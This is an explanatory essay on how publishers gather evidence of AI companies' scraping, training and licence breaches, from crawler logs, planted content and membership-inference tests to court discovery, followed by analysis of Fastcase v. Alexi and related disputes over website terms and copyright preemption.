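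Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, investigated after customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages despite blocks on its crawlers. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from a crawler that gave Perplexity's name. They attributed to Perplexity another 3 to 6 million a day from a crawler that presented itself as Chrome on a Mac and switched IP addresses when blocked. By those figures, a publisher searching its logs for Perplexity's name would miss between 11% and 23% of the requests. Cloudflare made the attribution using machine learning and network signals from tens of thousands of sites, which a single publisher couldn't do. A defendant could also dispute the attribution.

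Logs also can't show what happened to a page after the crawler fetched it. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic alleges 100,000 visits by the company's bots. Even if Anthropic accepted that number, Reddit couldn't tell from it which posts the company kept or whether it trained Claude on them.

Sometimes copying doesn't appear in the owner's logs because it happened elsewhere. According to PPC Land's *Reddit sues data scrapers and Perplexity over unauthorized content access*, Reddit alleges in its other lawsuit that three scraping companies opened nearly three billion Google results pages containing Reddit content during two weeks of July 2025. Those requests went to Google, so Reddit's servers did not record them.

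### Planted content and Reddit's test post

Reddit therefore published a test post that, it says, only Google's search crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answer engine was giving out its contents. Reddit argues in its complaint that Perplexity or the scrapers must have taken the post from Google's results pages.

Setting traps for copyists is an old method. Futurism's *Perplexity caught breaking rules* recounts how dictionary editors invented the word "esquivalience" for this purpose and caught Dictionary.com with it. A trap takes a few hours to set and can be very convincing, provided the owner can prove that there was only one route to the content. For example, Reddit would have to show that its settings worked and that no employee had shared the link.

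Reddit's complaint blames Perplexity "and/or" its co-defendants, so the test post doesn't identify who did the scraping. An answer that appears within hours is evidence of grounding, not training. Perplexity denies training AI models, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*. One post also can't show the scale of the scraping. Techdirt accepts that the content probably came through Google but sees nothing wrong with that, since Perplexity links to its sources as a search engine does. SerpApi, one of the scraping companies, strongly disagrees with Reddit's allegations.

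By August 2026, a judge had allowed most of Reddit's claims under federal copyright law to proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The judge decided only that the allegations were plausible, so no witness has yet been cross-examined about the test post.

Cloudflare ran a similar test on Perplexity and ChatGPT. Its staff bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, instructed all crawlers not to access them, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity described the content in detail, while ChatGPT's crawler read the same instruction and stopped. Because the testers named the domains in their questions, the result shows that Perplexity fetched forbidden pages on request, but not that it would have found them by itself.

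A newspaper could trace leaks down a syndication chain by giving each agency a slightly different version of a story. But an AI summary would probably reword an altered sentence, so the difference would have to be in a name or a fact, and a newspaper can't print false facts to catch a licensee. It could put them on a test page that no reader sees.

### Sampling answers: a breach in 1 answer in 500

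A publisher can check whether answers exceed word limits or omit links by asking the product questions and reading the replies. Reddit included this type of evidence in its complaint, where it alleges that Perplexity cited Reddit forty times as much after Reddit told it in May 2024 to stop scraping. A raw count of citations can rise just because a product has gained users, so asking the product the same questions every month is better.

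Suppose the company breaks the 75-word limit in 1 of every 500 answers that use the newspaper's articles. If the newspaper collects *n* of those answers at random, the chance that all comply is (499/500)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one breach is 1 − (499/500)ⁿ.

| Answers checked | Chance of finding at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 347 | 50% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,497 | 95% |
| 2,301 | 99% |

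Checking 1,497 answers by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 125 hours. Software can count words and links faster, but it makes mistakes. If it missed one breach in five, the newspaper would need 1,871 answers for the same 95% chance. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the compliant answers, it would flag about 15 of them in a batch of 1,497, along with two or three real breaches, and somebody would have to read all the flagged answers.

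A single confirmed breach proves that the company broke the clause, but it is a poor guide to how often the company does so. One breach in 1,497 answers is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 59,000. If the true rate were 1 in 500, the newspaper would need about 7,700 answers to estimate it to within 50% either way. The rate could matter if the contract tolerates occasional errors or sets a payment for each breach.

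The sample also has to resemble real use. Staff who ask a single question won't find a breach that occurs only after five follow-ups, and they can't question a bank's private assistant at all.

### Statistical tests for training data

A model's answers rarely show that it was trained on text in breach of a contract, so researchers look for subtler signs. A *membership inference* test estimates whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's words. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Clichés also get high probabilities, so one of the oldest tests, Zlib, compares the model's probabilities with how far a file-compression program can shrink the text.

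In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 18 tests of whether a model was trained on a given text. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, and compared texts from that data with unused texts matched as closely as possible on quality, date and vocabulary. The best tests reached an AUC of 0.68, which means they scored a random training text above a random unused one 68% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The more effective tests averaged 0.90 on one set of worked maths problems, 0.62 on web pages and 0.50 on academic papers, so a journal publisher would learn nothing from them. The tests also need word probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't reveal.

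Fine-tuning is easier to detect, since the model may see a small set of texts several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a method that caught 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, a 2019 model, when false positives (unused texts wrongly flagged) were held to 1%. At 0.1%, it caught 14.0%. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, tested a newer model, Llama 3.2, with a common form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. At 1% false positives, the average test caught only 4% to 6% of the training texts. When they had other AI models paraphrase the texts before training, it caught 2% to 3%, yet the fine-tuned model answered questions about the material about as well. The newspaper's clause forbids training on "anything made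 from" its articles, which includes paraphrases, the texts these tests caught least often.

Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, and the company trained on half of them. If the test detects 5% of the articles used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would flag 250 used articles and 50 unused ones. One flag in six would be wrong, so a flag couldn't prove that the company used that particular article. The total of 300 flags would be more persuasive, because the test should flag only about 100 articles if the company had used none of them.

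That argument depends on the 1% being right. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that nobody can establish that figure for a large commercial model, because doing so requires knowing how the same model would behave without the publisher's text, and retraining it is impractical. The publisher could use articles written after the model's training as a comparison, but Shi and colleagues found that a test's AUC could move by as much as 0.42 when they stopped matching the two groups of texts. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to limit the share of false identifications across a set of texts, though it too needs comparison texts that the company didn't use. Unpublished drafts might work, if the newspaper has enough of them.

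False accusations become more common as more owners test the same model, a problem that *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) raises for images. If 1,000 owners ran a test with a 1% false positive rate on a model that had used none of their work, about ten would get a positive result. Even a correct positive result doesn't prove a breach, because the company may have trained before the ban began or on a copy that a syndicator was entitled to sell.

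Ertan and colleagues call the tests "insufficient, on their own" for copyright auditing. That seems right given these error rates, although a positive result might help persuade a judge to order an inspection.

Zhang and colleagues see better prospects in planted text and in getting a model to reproduce training passages. Suppose a publisher writes 1,000 equally odd phrases, picks one at random and publishes only that one. A model that was not trained on the phrase has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others, and the test requires no retraining. It works only if training on the phrase leaves a detectable trace in the model. Weinberg's *SIGIL* (2026) reports detection rates of 33% to 78% for planted phrases, with 5% false positives, but these come from 36,000 simulated trials, not from trained models. A formula set the strength of the trace, so the results largely follow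 from his assumptions.

### Inspection under court order

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical tests of the model. American litigants can demand relevant records from each other through *discovery*. In September 2025, a magistrate judge ordered Anthropic to give the music publishers suing it the text and metadata of two datasets of pirated books, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The publishers can search the text for their lyrics without needing statistical tests.

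Inspection gives the strongest proof of any method here, but the owner has to start a lawsuit first, and the defendant can contest each request. *Anthropic asks the court to pause discovery* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that on 19 October 2026, Anthropic asked another judge to pause part of the discovery in a group of suits brought by authors until he had ruled on its motions to dismiss, with a hearing set for 17 December. That part includes whether Anthropic uploaded pieces of books to other people while downloading them.

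Reddit's case against Anthropic has moved slowly too. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025, partly for breach of its user agreement. In September 2026, Rijo reported that Anthropic had lost its bid to keep the case in federal court. Reddit needs Anthropic's records to connect the alleged bot visits to Claude's training. Reddit's lawyers would want to search the stored posts and training lists as freely as possible. Anthropic has an interest in limiting them to agreed search terms on a secure machine, because the files also show how it builds its models.

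A defendant may also offer the wrong records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes a discrimination case against Workday, which sells hiring software. Workday offered training data from one of its models, but the plaintiffs needed to know who had applied and how the software had scored them. An AI company accused of writing summaries longer than its license allows could offer its list of training datasets, which would contain none of the summaries.

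Judges are less willing to order inspections of companies outside the lawsuit. In September 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic provide evidence to authors and publishers suing Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026). A newspaper suing its news agency might find it easier to get records from a bank further down the chain, since the bank would hold the newspaper's own articles.

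### Receipts and ledgers for licensed access

Aegon, the system that Baskaran and colleagues propose, would create records before any dispute began. An AI company would ask a broker for a signed digital token stating what the company may do with an article, including whether it may train on the article. The publisher's server would check the signature and send the article, and the broker would record the transaction in a ledger.

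To stop the broker from rewriting the ledger unnoticed, the design gives every entry a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry does. The broker combines the hashes in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, which it signs and publishes. Changing an old entry would change that value. An auditor can check one transaction among a million with about 20 hashes.

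The AI company's software would also report when it fetched an article, split it up, converted it to embeddings, retrieved a piece for an answer and cited it. For AI agents running on Android phones, a secure chip would sign a receipt for each use. The broker would also refetch 5% of the articles to check that publishers had served what they promised. A publisher that cheated on 59 transactions would have a 95% chance of being caught.

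Checking the ledger cannot reveal an event that the AI company never recorded. Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that their system could detect forbidden training only if the company reported it honestly. A ledger that looks complete might even reassure a publisher whose articles were going into a second, unrecorded pipeline. So far the researchers have described a reference architecture and a method for measuring how much the system would slow requests.

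Commercial services are further along. TollBit, which charges bots for access, covers more than 500 publisher sites. Cashmere tracks usage and divides revenue for Wiley and Harvard Business Publishing. Neither service has published its protocol or keeps a ledger that outsiders can verify, so publishers have to trust their counts. Perplexity is both a customer of Cashmere and an investor in it.

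## A signed licence in court: Fastcase v. Alexi and the remedies for breach

Fastcase, an American legal publisher, began to suspect a breach of its data licence in spring 2025, when a sales team told Fastcase's Nina Jack that Alexi, a Toronto company, was telling lawyers its product was "backed by the Fastcase database". Jack looked at Alexi's website and learned that the memo-writing service Fastcase had supplied with data was now an AI research platform, according to Fastcase's *Counter-Defendants' Opposition to Alexi Technologies Inc.'s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). Fastcase had not analysed logs or planted text to find this out.

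The lawsuit that followed, *Fastcase v. Alexi*, concerns a licence signed a year before ChatGPT appeared. The parties have blacked out large parts of their filings, so what the public knows comes mostly from each side's arguments in its own favour.

### The agreement and the change of product

Fastcase sells subscriptions to a database of American law and licenses its raw case law to technology companies. In 2021 Alexi, then spelled Alexsei, sold legal memos. A lawyer sent in a question, Alexi's software found relevant cases, and a researcher checked the work before the lawyer received the memo.

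Fastcase and Alexi signed a Data License Agreement on 6 December 2021, under which Fastcase would deliver its case law and then new decisions every day. Alexi paid $240,000 a year, according to Alexi (2026). Alexi could use the data only for "internal research purposes", and never for "commercial purposes" or any purpose competitive with Fastcase. A separate section barred Alexi from publishing, copying or distributing the data without written consent. Either party could end the agreement if the other failed to fix a material breach within 30 days of written notice.

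Alexi dropped the human check in 2023 with Instant Memos, then added a chat interface in early 2024. In January 2025 it launched Advanced Legal Reasoning (ALR), which lets subscribers ask follow-up questions, request charts, letters and contract clauses, and open the full text of American cases on Alexi's own site.

Fastcase merged with vLex, another legal research company, in 2023. In June 2025 the legal software company Clio agreed to buy the combined business for about $1 billion.

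vLex sent Alexi a notice of breach on 27 October 2025, and Alexi denied the claim a week later. Fastcase ended the agreement on 26 November and sued the same day for breach of contract, trademark infringement and misuse of trade secrets. It stopped the daily updates on 3 December. Alexi countersued Fastcase, vLex and Clio.

Both sides then asked Judge Richard Leon, in Washington, D.C., for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. He scheduled a hearing for 8 July 2026 with 20 minutes for each side, according to LawSites, a legal technology news site. No ruling on those motions had been reported by early December 2026.

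### Two readings of the same words

| Words in the agreement | Fastcase's reading | Alexi's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "internal research purposes" | Alexi's team does the research; customers can't do their own through its product | Alexi's software does the research; customers never search the database |
| No "commercial purposes" | Alexi may sell memos but not a research subscription | Alexi may not resell the data in bulk or through a traditional research database |
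| Nothing "competitive with Fastcase" | No legal research platform built on the data | No database that customers search for themselves |
| "for Alexsei's legal memos" (in the preamble) | Finished memos only | Background, with no limit on the format of answers |
| No publishing, copying or distributing | No full opinions on Alexi's site | Alexi has to store the data, and showing a cited case isn't publishing |

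Alexi points out that the agreement never uses the word "human". Fastcase delivered the cases as XML files, a format meant for software. A subscription to Fastcase's own site cost $95 a month, so the $240,000 a year Alexi paid could have bought subscriptions for 210 lawyers. Alexi can hardly have paid that much for its staff to read raw files.

Fastcase replies that it never objected to software, only to customers directing the research. But customers always asked the questions, and Alexi says that even its early service could deliver a simple memo within 30 minutes, so it is hard to say how fast or how conversational the service had to become before the research stopped being internal. Under Alexi's reading, "internal" would exclude very little, because nearly every online service runs its software on its own systems. Fastcase's reading seems to me more natural for a chat in which the customer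 steers each step, but the word alone doesn't settle the dispute.

The ban on "commercial purposes" can't be read literally, because both sides agree that Alexi could sell memos. Fastcase finds an exception for memos in the preamble. Alexi relies on emails from before the signing, which described the limits as including bulk sale and use in a traditional research product. Fastcase answers that "include" introduces examples, and that another section already forbids selling the data. Neither reading fits the words well. If Judge Leon finds the clause ambiguous, its meaning may have to be decided at trial.

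Fastcase has a stronger argument on competition. The clause covers any competitive *purpose*, so Fastcase arguably doesn't need to prove that it lost a subscriber, though Alexi says Fastcase can't name one. Alexi's chief executive, Mark Doble, had also called Alexi "increasingly a legitimate alternative to incumbent legal research providers". Alexi responds that Fastcase has never offered a chatbot, and that the rival AI tool, Vincent AI, belongs to vLex. If "Fastcase" in the contract included every later owner, a licensee could become a competitor without changing its product, but Alexi says Fastcase doesn't argue for that reading.

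The preamble is of limited help to Fastcase. In Fastcase (2026), the company cites a District of Columbia decision that allows judges to use a preamble as evidence of what the parties meant, provided it is consistent with the rest of the contract. Alexi says its software always writes a memo first and turns it into a chart or letter only if the customer asks, without consulting the data again. On that account the data still goes into memos, though a customer who wanted an indemnity clause rewritten might not expect the software to write a memo first.

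Alexi's defence is probably weakest on its display of full-text opinions. A literal ban on copying makes no sense for a feed that Alexi had to store, but a ban on publishing it makes sense. Fastcase says that anyone with the web address could open the opinions on Alexi's site. Alexi calls this a very limited audience and notes that nobody owns copyright in judicial opinions. The lack of copyright does not defeat a contract claim, as *ProCD* showed with telephone listings, unless copyright law displaces the contract.

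Alexi also says Jack gave it permission by phone in 2022. Fastcase says Jack denies this, while Alexi says she claims only that she doesn't remember. The agreement required written consent, and Fastcase says Alexi has identified none.

Training has almost dropped out of the dispute. Proskauer had expected the case to show whether "internal research" covers training, because Fastcase's complaint alleged that Alexi trained its product on the data. But in a footnote to a redacted passage, Fastcase accepted that the training described there did not in itself breach the licence, as long as only Alexi's own team used the resulting tool.

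### Notice and years of silence

In its notice of breach, Fastcase accused Alexi of "commercially offering" a legal research product that competed with its own. Alexi calls this too vague to act on, since it had sold legal research commercially from the start. The notice didn't mention the chat interface, ALR or the display of cases. Alexi says it could easily have fixed the display of cases by linking to Fastcase's public pages again. Fastcase replies that it had never supplied such links.

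The letter also asked for an update within five business days. Fastcase says it still waited the full 30 days, and that Alexi never claimed to be confused about which product Fastcase meant. In its reply, Alexi said that it relied on the data "to provide its products" and did not offer to change anything.

If a court found Fastcase's notice too vague, the termination could be wrongful even if Alexi had broken the agreement, and Fastcase would then have committed a breach by stopping the updates. Alexi also argues that the inadequate notice defeats Fastcase's own claim. That seems less certain, because the 30-day clause is about ending the agreement.

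Alexi's other defence is *waiver*, which means giving up a right by words or conduct. Alexi says Fastcase accepted its payments for nearly four years without objecting. Fastcase gave Doble a "Fastcase 50" award in 2023 for his work on legal AI. That September, a vLex executive ordered a sample memo containing links to full cases and, according to Alexi, called the display "beneficial" to Fastcase.

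Fastcase says the award and the sample concerned the old service. The sample was a 29-page memo that arrived hours later, after a person had reviewed it. Fastcase also says Alexi's announcements of new products didn't reveal that the products used Fastcase's data.

The relevant period is shorter than four years when each feature is considered separately. ALR was less than ten months old when the notice arrived, which is little time to infer that Fastcase had accepted it. Waiver is more plausible for the case display, which dated from 2022, although the requirement of written consent counts against it. Fastcase says it learned the extent of the hosting only during the lawsuit. But according to LawSites, by December 2025 Fastcase was citing a public demonstration from that May in which Alexi showed users full-text cases.

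### The option Clio wanted gone

Alexi says the breach claim was a pretext. Its licence gave any company that bought Alexi an option to purchase Fastcase's whole archive of some 15 million cases "with no restrictions", as Alexi (2026) quotes the clause. Clio was about to pay $1 billion for a business built on that archive when, Alexi says, it found the clause.

According to Alexi, Fastcase's founder, Ed Walters, asked Doble on 20 October 2025 to give up the option for nothing and warned that there "would be trouble" if he refused. The notice of breach came a week later.

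Fastcase doesn't deny that Clio cared about the archive option. It says the purchase agreement provided for amending Alexi's licence to deal with both the breach and the option, or ending the licence if that failed, and ruled out any payment to Alexi. But Fastcase says it found the breach independently, and it cites staff who described Alexi in May 2025 as "very obviously in breach". Alexi says no document shows anyone at Fastcase raising a breach before Clio raised the option in late June, though a dated message from May would undermine that claim.

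Alexi might lose even if it proves that the termination was a pretext. In *CorpCar v. Carey* (2024), the District of Columbia's highest court let a licensor end a contract over the licensee's material breach, even if the licensor's real motive was different. The exception is when the licensor caused the breach or obstructed the licensee's performance. Alexi argues that the breach in *CorpCar* was effectively conceded, whereas Alexi denies any breach. It also argues that Clio and vLex engineered the termination in a way that falls within the exception. I doubt the exception applies, since nobody forced Alexi to launch a chatbot. The motive matters more if Alexi did not breach the contract, because it would then support Alexi's claims of bad faith and interference.

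The option may have survived the end of the licence. Alexi says Fastcase now admits that it did, although Walters had told two potential buyers of Alexi that they wouldn't get the archive.

### What courts can order

A supplier can *terminate* without asking a court. Termination is an effective remedy with case law, because a legal research tool that lacks this month's decisions is risky to use. But the supplier risks being wrong about its right to terminate. Alexi says Fastcase owed it updates until at least the end of 2026.

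An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. On 10 December 2025 Alexi asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency injunction, to get the feed back. Judge Leon refused eight days later in a two-page order. Alexi had to show harm that was "certain and great" and that money couldn't repair, but its losses were mainly economic, and he found them "too speculative". He didn't consider who was right about the contract.

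Alexi later withdrew its request for a longer interim injunction and asked for a quick decision on liability, and the judge agreed in February 2026. By June, Alexi was telling the court that it had laid off most of its staff. A publisher trying to stop an AI company in the middle of a lawsuit would face the same test, and the company could argue that a fee would repair the harm because the publisher sells licences. The music publishers suing Anthropic have also failed to get an interim order against training.

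*Damages* for breach of contract aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. For Fastcase, one measure is the difference between what Alexi paid and the price of a licence that covered ALR. Fastcase says Alexi got a heavy startup discount. Alexi says Fastcase charged another company the same price for a much broader licence that even allowed a competing research platform. If that is right, and Fastcase lost no subscribers, it might win the case but recover very little. The judge has left damages for a later phase.

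Courts seldom order a party that broke a contract to hand over its profits, but in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015) the US Supreme Court made Nebraska pay $1.8 million of its gains, on top of Kansas's losses, for taking more water than an agreement between the states allowed. In England in 2000, the House of Lords gave the government the royalties still owed to George Blake, a spy whose memoir broke a promise of secrecy. American trademark and trade secret law lets plaintiffs recover a defendant's gains more readily, which makes Fastcase's claims under those laws useful. A court would still have to decide how much of a chatbot's revenue came from one supplier's data.

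*Destruction* can apply to the data or to the model. A court can enforce a deletion clause, and American copyright law also lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies. *The New York Times* asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models in its 2023 complaint. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors required it to destroy pirated files, but not its models. The clearest examples of model deletion come from a regulator, the US Federal Trade Commission. In a 2021 settlement with the agency, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models trained on its users' pictures.

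A judge would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a large model over one licence, since the model also contains the work of thousands of other owners. Such an order would be even harder to get in *Fastcase v. Alexi*, now that Fastcase has accepted that some of the training was allowed.

### A licence that may bind the supplier

Clio is also disputing its obligations under an older licence from the same family of companies. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Virginia to rule that it doesn't have to supply case law to ROSS Intelligence (Ambrogi, 2026, *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*). ROSS, a legal research startup, closed in January 2021 because of a copyright suit by Thomson Reuters. The appeal court ruled against ROSS in that suit (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

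ROSS signed its licence in 2017 with Casemaker, which later merged with Fastcase. It paid $900,000 for the database, which it could keep permanently, and agreed to pay $50,000 a year for updates. The agreement for updates renewed automatically every three years unless ROSS gave notice. In June 2026 ROSS's co-founder Andrew Arruda wrote to Clio to say that ROSS was restarting and to ask what it owed.

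ROSS says the licence renewed in 2020, 2023 and 2026 and runs until 2029. It relies on emails from February 2021, in which Jack, the Fastcase employee who also features in the Alexi case, suggested pausing the invoices and Arruda agreed that things were "on pause for now". Clio says the emails concerned only the invoices and that the contract could be changed only by a signed document. Clio also says ROSS had stopped paying by mid-2020 and then stayed silent for more than five years.

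Clio's argument makes more common sense, since few suppliers would expect a closed company to return after five years and demand its feed. But ROSS says it never received the notice and 30 days to cure that the contract required. When Clio sent a notice in September 2026, Arruda offered to pay the same day and asked for an invoice, which Clio refused to send. If Clio is right about when the payments stopped, the arrears would be a little over $300,000. By paying that, ROSS would regain daily American case law at a 2017 price, though such data has since become much more valuable.

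Clio isn't trying to take back the cases ROSS already has. The "perpetual" half of the licence continues whatever the court decides about updates, and the parties can hardly have foreseen in 2017 what a language model might do with it.

### Wording for technology nobody has seen

Long before AI, courts had to decide whether film licences covered new technology. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), a federal appeals court in California held that a 1969 licence to use a song in a film, including on television, didn't cover videocassettes. Ten years later, in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney*, another appeals court held that a 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in *Fantasia* did cover home video. The court gave the words their most reasonable meaning and expected a party that wanted an exception to have negotiated one.

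The second approach would suit Alexi, which stresses that Fastcase drafted the agreement and could have included a limit on automation. Fastcase also knew about the automation, because in October 2021 Doble had described Alexi to Walters as "an AI company fully automating the production of legal research memoranda". Fastcase can more plausibly argue that nobody discussed a chatbot. The film cases concerned copyright licences, so they are only a guide to a contract governed by District of Columbia law.

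Both of Clio's disputes would have been smaller if the contracts had required the parties to talk. A contract could require the licensee to describe each new product in writing before using the data for it. Fastcase could not then have claimed ignorance of ALR, and Alexi could not have relied on an award. A contract for a feed like ROSS's could end automatically after, say, six months without payment.

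The limit on Alexi's product also belonged in the main clauses, not in the preamble. An invented replacement might read:

> The Licensee may use the Data, by any method, to write answers to its customers' legal questions. Customers may see up to 200 words from each case cited, but may not search the Data or open whole cases. The Licensee will describe any new product in writing 60 days before that product uses the Data.

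This wording avoids "internal" and "commercial". It also sets how much text customers may see, which deals with Proskauer's question of whether showing public-domain text on a screen counts as publishing. The wording would plainly allow a chatbot, so Fastcase would have wanted a higher price in 2021, if it had thought of chatbots at all. Lawyers would dislike the 200-word limit because they need to read a case before they cite it, and Alexi would have to send them elsewhere for the full text.

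The clause would still let a customer's AI agent ask 10,000 questions overnight and collect 200 words from a different part of the same cases each time. The agent would be getting answers to legal questions, as the clause allows, but by morning the customer might have a fairly complete copy of the database. A cap on the number of questions would help if the parties agreed to it before signing.

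## Website terms, copyright preemption and user rights

Fastcase and Alexi both signed the contract they are fighting over, but most companies that copy from websites have not signed one. A newspaper can put "no AI training" at the foot of every page, but to sue an AI company for breach of contract, it must show that the company agreed to those words. In the United States, it must also show that federal copyright law does not override its claim under state contract law.

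### When a visit counts as agreement

American courts usually enforce *clickwrap* terms, which require a visitor to press "I agree". *Browsewrap* terms are posted behind a link, often at the bottom of the page, and using the site is supposed to count as accepting them. Courts generally refuse to enforce these because a visitor who never noticed the link hasn't agreed to them.

A visitor who knew about a website's terms has a weaker argument that it never agreed to them. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company searched a database of domain names every day and saw the owner's conditions only after each search. The federal appeals court in New York held that the company had accepted the conditions by continuing to search. *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (Levi, Epstein and Feirman) describes a similar finding in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024).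 The court treated Bright Data, which sells scraped datasets and scraping tools, as a sophisticated business that was well aware of X's ban on scraping.

AI companies are therefore easier to bind to website terms than ordinary readers. If a newspaper emails its terms to an AI company's lawyers and the company keeps crawling the site, it can hardly claim it didn't know about them. AI companies' own terms can also fail for lack of notice. In August 2026, a California judge refused xAI's request to move a user's privacy suit to Texas under the terms of its chatbot, Grok, because the sign-up and chat screens didn't give conspicuous enough notice of those terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

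The terms also have to cover what the company did. Meta lost a claim against Bright Data in January 2024 because the judge read Meta's terms as not forbidding logged-out scraping of public pages. Reddit is testing a login-only mode that would close that gap.

Reddit presents its user agreement as binding on every visitor, human or bot. Rijo reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Anthropic's lawyer agreed that the terms allow bots to visit the site but not to scrape it. He did not concede that Anthropic had accepted those terms, and he called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain".

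Even a login page that makes every visitor accept a site's terms can't bind a company that never visits. Reddit alleges that Perplexity got Reddit posts from Google's results pages, in which case Reddit's terms would not apply to that copying.

### The two-part test and the extra element

State law governs contracts, but Section 301 of the US Copyright Act displaces state claims that merely duplicate copyright. Courts first ask whether the material falls within the subject matter of copyright, and then whether the state-law right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy.

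Articles, posts and songs plainly pass the first step. Many courts hold that facts recorded in a written work pass too, even though copyright doesn't protect the facts. The telephone listings in *ProCD* passed for this reason, so the outcome depended on the second step.

At the second step, a claim survives if it requires an *extra element*, something the plaintiff must prove besides the copying and that changes the nature of the claim. Suppose a company's crawler copies 10,000 newspaper articles. A claim that the company copied them without permission is in substance a copyright claim, so it doesn't survive. If the company promised to pay one cent per article and didn't, its failure to pay the $100 it owed is an extra element. So is breaking a promise to send no more than one request per second, because copyright law doesn't regulate the speed of copying.

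Courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough by itself to avoid copyright preemption. The Seventh Circuit thought so in *ProCD* because a contract binds only its parties. On that reasoning, a bare promise not to copy is enforceable.

*ML Genius v. Google* reached the opposite result. Genius runs a website that displays song lyrics under licence from the songwriters or their publishers. Its terms forbade visitors to copy the lyrics commercially. Genius suspected that the lyrics in Google's search results came from its site, so it planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern then appeared on Google. Google said an outside supplier had provided the text.

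Genius lost its contract claim despite having better evidence of copying than most publishers will get. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the claim was in substance about copying and that federal copyright law therefore preempted it. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023, so the appeals courts still disagree on preemption.

The results differ partly because ProCD's customer had to accept the licence, while Genius relied on terms that visitors never had to click. In *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal* (2012), a dispute about an idea for a television series, the Second Circuit also allowed a claim over a promise to pay. An AI company that signed a paid licence with a New York publisher therefore couldn't use preemption to avoid paying, but a company that ignored a "do not copy" notice might avoid the contract claim altogether.

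### A contract that conflicts with copyright's purposes

A contract that passes the two-part test can still be preempted if enforcing it would obstruct Congress's purposes for copyright. The court decided *X v. Bright Data* on this ground, called *conflict preemption*.

X's terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent and required anyone reusing its content to use the tools it licenses. In May 2024 a federal court in California dismissed X's suit, concluding that X was building a "private copyright system". Levi and colleagues give three reasons for the ruling. First, X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so a right to stop others from copying the posts would give X more than copyright does. Second, the ban would block copying that fair use allows. Third, it would give X control over posts too short or plain for copyright to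 protect, which anyone may otherwise use.

The court did not rule out claims that serve a substantial state interest outside copyright, such as privacy. It also accepted that improper access to a company's computers can break the law, but found that X hadn't adequately alleged damage to its servers. When X tried again later that year, the judge let it pursue claims that scraping had strained its servers.

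Levi and colleagues think the result might have been different if X had owned the posts or held an exclusive licence. A newspaper that owns its articles would avoid the first objection but not the other two, because its ban could still prevent fair use and restrict use of the facts in its stories. Before *Bright Data*, most courts had looked only at the two-part test. *Bright Data* is a trial court ruling, so other judges don't have to follow it.

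### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court and didn't claim copyright infringement. Like X, it has only a non-exclusive licence to most of the posts it wants to protect. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, said that copyright claims are harder to prove and state law gives Reddit "more levers". Fair use is also a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

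Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that all five claims were really about copying. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back on 30 March 2026. She accepted that Reddit's content falls within the subject matter of copyright, but found that every claim had an extra element beyond copying, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*.

| Claim | What the judge found beyond copying |
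|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Limits on methods of access, and a ban on conduct that impairs Reddit's systems |
| Unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly) | Bypassing technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here servers) | Bypassing technical safeguards |
| Interference with contract | Bypassing measures that protect the privacy Reddit promised its users |
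| Unfair competition | Among other things, telling the public that Anthropic obeyed Reddit's instructions to crawlers while allegedly ignoring them |

The order decides only which court hears the case. Judge Thompson did write that Anthropic and Reddit "are contractually bound" by the user agreement, but she was working from the allegations in Reddit's complaint, which Anthropic hadn't yet had to answer on the merits. Anthropic also had the burden of proof, and federal courts resolve any doubt about removal in favour of sending the case back to state court.

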